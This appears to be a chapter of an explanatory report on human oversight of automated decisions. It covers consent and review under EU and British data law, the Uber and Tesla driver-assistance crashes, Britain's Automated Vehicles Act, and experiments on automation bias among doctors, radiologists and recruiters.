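Specific consent is easier for the loan applicant to give, because she is asking for one loan and the form can describe one decision. Her consent would stop being specific if the bank later used the same ticked box to lower her credit card limit. The driver's screen covers at least four things: which trips he is offered, what they pay, how the platform assesses his conduct, and whether he keeps his account. He may well want software to offer him trips, because a human dispatcher would be slower, without wanting it to dismiss him. A separate request for each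 use would let him agree to the first and refuse the second.

The hardest condition for the platform to meet is that the driver consents freely. Under the GDPR, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and a driver who refused would lose his whole income. The regulation also requires courts to look closely at any contract that is conditional on consent to data processing the contract does not need. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to what an employer asks. A self-employed driver who works through one platform and has a car loan is no freer to refuse.

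The borrower's urgent need for money to repair her leaking roof does not by itself make her consent invalid. People in need validly agree to operations, tenancies and loans, and a rule that ignored their agreement would shut them out of all three. If she cannot borrow elsewhere, the problem is the bank's condition that software alone must decide.

The GDPR's test for consent is whether the applicant could refuse this particular use of her data without detriment. A defender of the bank could argue that the automated offer benefits her, since the bank might not lend at all if paying staff to assess a €6,000 loan made it unprofitable. An offer that leaves her better off does not coerce her, but she may still have had no say in who decides on the loan. If her consent is invalid, the bank does not have to turn her away, but it must find another exception or have a person decide.

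Having several lenders does not necessarily give her more choice. If five banks all apply the same agency's score automatically, she can choose her interest rate but not how they judge her. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues more broadly that people can have many options while losing the capacity to understand, question or revise the terms on which those options appear. Ji is concerned with decisions that shape a whole life, and a roof loan is a smaller matter, but in both cases it would be a mistake to measure choice by the number of options.

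Withdrawing consent helps neither the borrower nor the driver much. The law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal does not undo what happened before. If the bank's software refuses the borrower on Tuesday, withdrawing on Wednesday leaves the refusal in place. The driver in effect agrees again with every trip, so withdrawal could protect him from future decisions. But if the platform then stops sending him trips, he is in the same position as on the morning when the screen appeared. When a single decision has already gone wrong, the right to contest it is far more useful than the right to withdraw consent.

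The driver's consent therefore fails at least two of the conditions, and rewording the screen could not make it valid. The borrower's consent could be valid, depending on what the bank offers people who refuse.

### A human alternative

Suppose a bank lets a loan applicant choose between an automated answer in two minutes and a loan officer's answer in three working days, at the same interest rate. If she picks the software, her consent seems valid. She may want a quick answer, prefer not to explain her divorce to a stranger, or have met a loan officer who disliked her accent. A law that stopped people from declining a human decision would be paternalistic and would serve her badly.

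In a 2023 dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU Court of Justice held that a company's dominant position does not by itself make users' consent invalid. But it also held that users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need and still receive an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary. The case concerned personalised advertising, but the same principle applies to a platform that seeks users' consent to automated account closures.

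Consent then depends largely on whether the human alternative is equivalent to the automated one. The loan officer must be able to reach a different result and must have more evidence than the software's score. If the human decision takes six weeks, an applicant who urgently needs to repair a leaking roof will choose the software. If an officer's time costs the bank €40, charging applicants that fee is tolerable for a €6,000 loan but prohibitive for one of €200, so the poorest applicants would be left with the automated decision.

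People who expect a low score have more reason to ask for a human decision, and a bank that notices this could treat the request itself as a bad sign. Applicants with average prospects would then avoid asking so as not to look suspicious. Those who still asked would be an even riskier group, which would seem to confirm the bank's view. To keep the human option usable, the bank would have to prevent both its software and its officers from taking the applicant's choice into account.

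An alternative for the driver could be a setting that has a trained person review any proposed block before it takes effect, while he keeps working and receives the same trips as everybody else. When a block cannot wait, for instance because someone else seems to be driving with his account, the platform could suspend him at once and have a person look at the evidence within hours. Low ratings build up over months, so they don't call for immediate suspension.

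Even valid consent offers limited protection. It authorises a decision but does not make it accurate. Each person consents only to the decision in their own case, so consent could not have exposed the pattern in whom the Dutch model selected. When a public authority decides, individual consent is seldom free, as with the housing claimant who needed money for her rent. The authority normally has to rely on legislation instead, and the relevant consent is the political consent of citizens.

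### The British rules since February 2026

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by software alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It needs only an ordinary lawful ground for processing the data, such as its own legitimate interests. Restrictions close to the old ones still apply to sensitive data. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a guide from London's local government innovation office, describes the change as a relaxation that allows more decisions to be fully automated.

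In return, the organisation owes the person four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These have applied since 5 February 2026.

After the change, a British bank no longer needs a borrower to tick a box consenting to automated decisions. She loses little, since that consent might never have been valid, and she gains a clear set of safeguards that apply whatever legal justification the bank uses. Organisations also have somewhat less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because full automation is now lawful. An openly automated decision that she can contest may be better than one that a loan officer only pretended to make.

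The driver loses more under the British rules. In the EU, a regulator can prohibit a platform from letting software close accounts on its own, before anyone has lost a day's income. In Britain, the platform may generally do this if the safeguards are in place, and a human gets involved when the driver asks. If he earns £700 a week and a reviewer reinstates him after a fortnight, he has lost £1,400 even though the procedure worked, and none of the four safeguards gives him that money back.

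How well a system of objections protects people depends heavily on how many of them object. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who has to approve every refusal in advance has little time for each and catches 40 of the mistakes. Suppose instead that the lender follows the British model and ten of the 100 ask for a human review. This reviewer has more time for each case and hears the applicant's own account, so she catches nine of the ten mistakes. She catches a much larger share of the mistakes she reviews than the first reviewer, but corrects far fewer in total. If 50 of the 100 had objected, she would have corrected 45 at the same rate, more than the first reviewer did.

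These figures are invented, but the low response to the Robodebt letters gives some reason to expect that few people would object. The British model would look better if organisations had to put the offer of human review at the top of every refusal, with a button to request it.

### How much involvement is meaningful?

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review now has two roles in British law. It helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must carry it out to comply. Meaningful human review before a decision takes the case outside the four safeguards, one of which is human review afterwards. The boundary between solely automated decisions and others therefore matters at least as much as it did under the old article.

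Employers can easily make solely automated decisions in recruitment without realising it. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software scores them all, and a manager reads the 50 applications with the highest scores. Those 50 applicants received a human decision, but the other 1,950 received a solely automated one, although the employer may believe that a manager chose the shortlist. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says that human involvement must extend to every candidate, not only those who score highly. Helping to design the scoring model does not count as human involvement.

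The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". These employers had not realised this, so they were probably not offering the safeguards. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make if an employer considers only the people it hires and overlooks those it rejects.

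The ICO's *Human review* also says that an organisation should give its reviewers suitable training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions, and should log each override with the reasons. These measures correspond fairly closely to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. A log of overrides would also have given the Amsterdam judges evidence to examine.

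Huq observes that the four safeguards do not cover decisions in which a person really does think about the software's advice, even when the advice materially influences the outcome. For public bodies, Huq finds a partial substitute in an older rule that officials must take reasonable steps to learn what they need to know before they decide. A 1976 case about Tameside, a council in northern England, illustrates the rule. An education secretary had ordered the council to proceed with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that it could select pupils for them in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The judges held that he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

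Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, the duty to take reasonable steps to be informed before deciding should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable. Under this approach, a housing agency that never asked how often its address register was out of date would have a weak defence. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough for AI that endangers fundamental rights. Huq replies that the test already becomes more demanding as reliance grows. On either view, the duty binds only public authorities, so it does not protect a driver or a bank's customer.

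In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The EU's AI Act imposes a related oversight duty for high-risk systems.

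The Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, according to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026). Organisations would have to state when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people. This duty could matter more than the test for reviewers, because it would seem to cover decisions that a human signs as well. A loan applicant, for example, can't dispute a score if she does not know the loan officer saw one. The recommendations do not bind the government.

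An independent view is also harder to secure than the committee's wording suggests. Once a loan officer has seen a score of 0.9 for the risk of default, she can't easily read the payslips without being influenced by it. A bank could have her record her own judgement before it shows her the score, and then give reasons if she changes her mind. This would be good evidence that she was really involved in the decision, but it would take up most of the time the software was meant to save.

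## Road vehicles: drivers left to supervise automation

Someone supervising a car that steers and brakes by itself may have two seconds to step in, while a loan officer who doubts a score can put the file aside and return to it later. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was "on the loop", meaning that her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

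### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The road was dry and lit, and Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes on a route the company's cars had covered about 50,000 times.

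| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | No change |
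| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back from braking |
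| About 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | No change | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | No change | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but it never correctly predicted where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. When it continued to classify her as a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, but she was walking across it. If the software had kept her positions, it could have predicted where she was going even while classifying her as an "unknown object", because the positions formed a line leading into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered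 them and trained for them.

Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a hazard called for very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her during that second. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. On a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force, braking at the software's limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph.

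The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when the British testing centre Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either missed it or hit it much more slowly than Uber's car had hit Herzberg. Uber later changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's system on, so the technical conflict was solvable.

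With both braking systems held back, avoiding a crash depended on the operator. Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down to where she had put the phone. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

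### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the operator's position 35 years earlier, in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the rest, which is often the hardest part of the job. The operator must then watch a machine that seldom fails and do better than the machine when it does fail.

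Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Uber's operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes. Giving people something to do does not reliably help, because they can log numbers without noticing what they are. Uber had given its operators a tablet for noting unusual events, which gave them another reason to look away from the road.

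Skills also fade without practice, and a takeover demands more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Two of the three had little experience outside highly automated Airbuses. Lost skill does not explain the Tempe crash, though, since the operator knew how to brake.

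A person who takes over also needs to know what is happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas Uber's operator looked up about one second before the impact.

These effects can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. The driver has to correct it most weeks, so she stays alert and catches 99 mistakes out of 100, missing one every 10,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software so that it makes a mistake only every 5,000 miles. She now goes for months without intervening, starts reading her messages and catches only half the mistakes. She still misses one every 10,000 miles, so the car is no safer, even though its software makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

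Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training. She suggested regular periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, in her view nobody should build the system.

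Uber took away automatic protection and relied instead on a human check that it had also weakened. Until autumn 2017 its cars carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then combined the jobs, partly to put more cars on the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but did not treat the violations as evidence that the job itself made it hard to stay attentive.

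### The moral crumple zone and the operator's guilt

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the system's structure directs the blame. Under certification rules, for instance, an autopilot is working correctly if it hands over control with the specified warning, so any failure after the handover counts as the pilot's.

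At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

Operators do not always take the blame for such accidents. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after its operators typed commands too quickly. Months of investigation had traced the fault to the software before the public heard about it, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were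 possible.

Elish wrote about public blame before prosecutors had decided whom to charge, but the legal outcome was similar. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

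However, the operator had much more control than the term implies. Uber paid her to watch the road. She had completed three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The company banned phones. Her brakes worked, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. Boredom may explain a wandering mind, but it does not excuse streaming a show throughout a drive on public roads. Her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages, but even then she was not watching the road. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

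In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the driver had causal power and could easily have had epistemic access. Her self-control is more debatable because the job undermined it, but she had not lost it. She breached a clear duty, and her conviction was fair.

Uber can still be responsible, because two parties can each be responsible for the same death. The NTSB named the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes. Uber's managers had months, rather than seconds, to bring back the second operator, check the recordings or solve the problem with Volvo's brakes. The prosecutor decided only whether there was a basis for criminal charges, which is a narrower question than whether the company was at fault.

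The idea of a moral crumple zone therefore fits the criminal outcome better than it fits the operator's conduct. She was at fault, but she was the only person convicted for a crash that her employer had made much more likely. There was no responsibility gap, because both she and Uber's managers could have foreseen the danger.

Herzberg had no say in Uber's test because pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot decline to take part. She could have consented only indirectly, as a citizen whose state permitted the testing, but Arizona had no process for examining a company's safety plans before testing began. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona still had not created such a process.

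### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In a case over a similar crash, a civil jury has since divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

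In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It found that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

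Fortune (2025) reports that McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted and had settled separately with the victims. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It argued that its technology had nothing to do with the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. That is a serious objection to blaming the software for failing to slow down, but the victims' lawyers complained that even the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the car could do. A jury could reasonably think that McGee reached for his phone at 62 mph only because he trusted the car to drive itself.

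Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. Electrek (2026) calls the verdict the first major victory over Tesla in a wrongful death case about Autopilot.

The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensation. Applying that limit to the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about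 $170 million, but Tesla would still bear a third of the fault. A Florida bill to restrict such awards against makers of driver assistance systems had failed in committee in March.

The contrast with Tempe does not prove that Tesla behaved worse than Uber, because a civil jury can split a loss into percentages, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. Uber also settled its civil case, so no jury assigned it a share. But the Florida jury considered whether a company should have expected people to stop paying attention and designed its product accordingly, which was not at issue in the operator's prosecution. The NTSB had already found overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, involving cars that needed constant supervision.

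### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible for what before a crash happens. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

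Each authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, has not committed an offence. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can face criminal charges if the company hides or falsifies safety information. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

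For victims, an earlier law from 2018 matters more. It generally makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Some cars will still ask a person to take over, for instance when leaving a motorway. The Act requires the car to give a clear signal and enough time, and to deal safely with a person who does not respond. The user keeps the immunity during that time. The car has to manage sudden emergencies itself, as Bainbridge advised. This does not fully solve her problem, because somebody who has spent an hour reading may need a long time to understand the traffic around them. Regulators will have to decide how many seconds are enough. A user who takes over becomes responsible for the driving from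 then on, however poorly prepared they are.

The Act would not have protected either of the American drivers. Uber's test car was not fit for authorisation, so a safety driver in Britain would still have been legally responsible for it. McGee would also be the driver under British law, because Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road. The Act restricts how cars like his are marketed, by making it an offence to lead people to believe that a vehicle can drive itself when it has no authorisation. Drivers would at least know which kind of car they had bought, but those who must supervise automation would still find it hard to pay attention.

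No one has yet tested the new arrangement in practice. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. How well it works will depend a great deal on whether the regulator can use a company's own data to establish what its software did, as the NTSB did with Uber's.

### Driverless services and safety

Removing the driver can make a car safer than leaving someone to supervise it. In the earlier example, the driver missed one mistake every 10,000 miles. Software that made a dangerous mistake once in a million miles would be a hundred times safer than that, even with nobody watching.

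The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise the software in uncertain situations but do not steer the car. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. In the company's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious crashes was 91 per cent.

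Waymo has an interest in these results, and comparisons with human drivers depend on estimates of how many crashes people fail to report. But unreported crashes are unlikely to explain such large differences, particularly for serious injuries, which the police seldom miss. Deaths are harder to compare because Americans have roughly one to one and a half road deaths per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles is too few to measure a difference reliably. The figures also come from cities with little snow, and don't show how another company's software would perform.

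Evidence of a safety benefit is much weaker for cars that a driver must supervise. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Many of these cars also have automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes, without requiring the driver to pay less attention. Automated steering and speed control may make a long journey more comfortable, but that comfort also makes it easier for the driver to look at a phone.

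Driverless cars can still fail in ways that a human driver would not. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Because the cars share software, one fault can cause the same mistake in every car until engineers correct it. The correction also reaches every car, whereas a lesson learned by one human driver does not reach other drivers.

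On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have stayed put and got out to look. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and regulators accused the company of failing to tell them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The service might have continued despite the software's mistake if Cruise's managers had told regulators everything at once.

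## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

People who review loan applications or diagnoses usually have more time than a driver, but they can still make the results worse. They correct some of a machine's mistakes but also overturn some of its correct results, and they can add more mistakes than they remove.

### When review reduces errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant housing benefit. Suppose the software gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

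final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the software decides 10,000 claims and gets 5 per cent wrong, it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of them corrects 200 and leaves 300. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 285 errors. The total is then 585, or 5.85 per cent, so the agency would have made fewer mistakes without her. This happens even though she overturns only a small share of the correct decisions, because there are 19 of them for every wrong one.

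Review helps only if the final error rate is lower than e. That condition simplifies to ec > (1 − e)f, or

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to overturn a wrong decision than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct decisions for every wrong one. This means more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the example, only 200 of 485 were right.

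The condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves. For a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors, the limits are:

| Software's error rate | Correct decisions for every wrong one | Share of correct decisions she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

A reviewer who was useful when the software got a fifth of its claims wrong can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if she works as before. Her work would probably change too. She might overturn fewer correct decisions because she trusts the software more, but she would also catch fewer errors, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of reliable machines.

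The formula counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. If refusing someone who is entitled to benefit does ten times as much harm as paying someone who isn't, then correcting 200 wrongful refusals prevents more harm than adding 285 mistaken payments causes. An agency that takes this view could have its staff review only the refusals.

To make fewer errors than she or the software would alone, a reviewer has to know when to trust the software and when to trust herself. If she always follows her own judgement, her error rate replaces the software's, and if she always agrees with the software, her review changes nothing. Most of the experiments below test whether reviewers can tell when to trust the software.

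### Mammograms and automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

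Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

The very experienced radiologists also rejected some good advice, giving a wrong rating about 18 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. Putting their figures into the formula, with 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, gives a final error rate of about 29 per cent, barely better than following every suggestion. For the inexperienced radiologists it is 38 per cent. If only 5 per cent of suggestions had been wrong and the very experienced radiologists had behaved the same way, their error rate would have been nearly 20 per cent, four times the machine's. They might well have deferred more to a more accurate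 system, so this calculation illustrates a risk and does not predict error rates in real clinics.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November, tested whether doctors notice when an accurate AI system starts to malfunction. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

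The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline.

In the first block, the AI was wrong on one recording in ten, and the participants were wrong on nearly two in ten. To reach that total, they must have overturned between about 10 per cent of the AI's correct answers, if they caught none of its errors, and about 21 per cent, if they caught all of them. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, so they were correcting many of its mistakes, but they did worse than people who judged the same recordings without it.

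Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so that block directly measures the share of errors participants caught, which was 58 per cent. This was an extreme test, and the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a clue that something was broken. The clue may have confused people, and tiredness could have contributed because the blocks always came in the same order, but neither explains why so few people noticed that the system had become useless.

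### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A common remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of the participants to classify each recording alone, then keep or change their answer after seeing the machine's recommendation.

Having people judge before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap may be chance, so the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence against relying on it as a safeguard. The judge-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but participants then gave up correct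 answers because the AI's recommendation differed.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable in each individual case. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. On her assumptions, only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2 per cent, of all recordings, and only the doctor is right in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2 per cent. She should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements.

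The number of disagreements should have alarmed participants. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, a participant would disagree with it on about two recordings in ten, but in the last block she would disagree on eight. People seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion, because their confidence in their own classifications fell faster than their trust in the AI. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they had little evidence to weigh against the 96 per cent figure.

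A computer could easily count the disagreements and alert the hospital when they rise. Having the doctor judge first would then create a useful record, even if it didn't improve the doctor's final answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may also preserve diagnostic skill, while making diagnosis take longer.

### Recruiters and lenders with discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct unfair advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

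The researchers drew the applicants from 528 members of the public, who had added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version left both out. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if the person they chose had performed well. A third of them had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers warned people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

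The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They somewhat favoured women when they worked without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Weak influence can still produce discrimination if it shifts a few choices in every hundred in the same direction.

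In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but whether the second holds depends on the AI. Because the professionals often ignored the generic AI, their choices probably favoured men less than its advice did. When they ignored the fair AI, they reintroduced a bias by nationality that it did not have. Human review weakens the AI's influence on decisions, which reduces bias if the AI is more biased than the reviewer and increases it if the reviewer is more biased.

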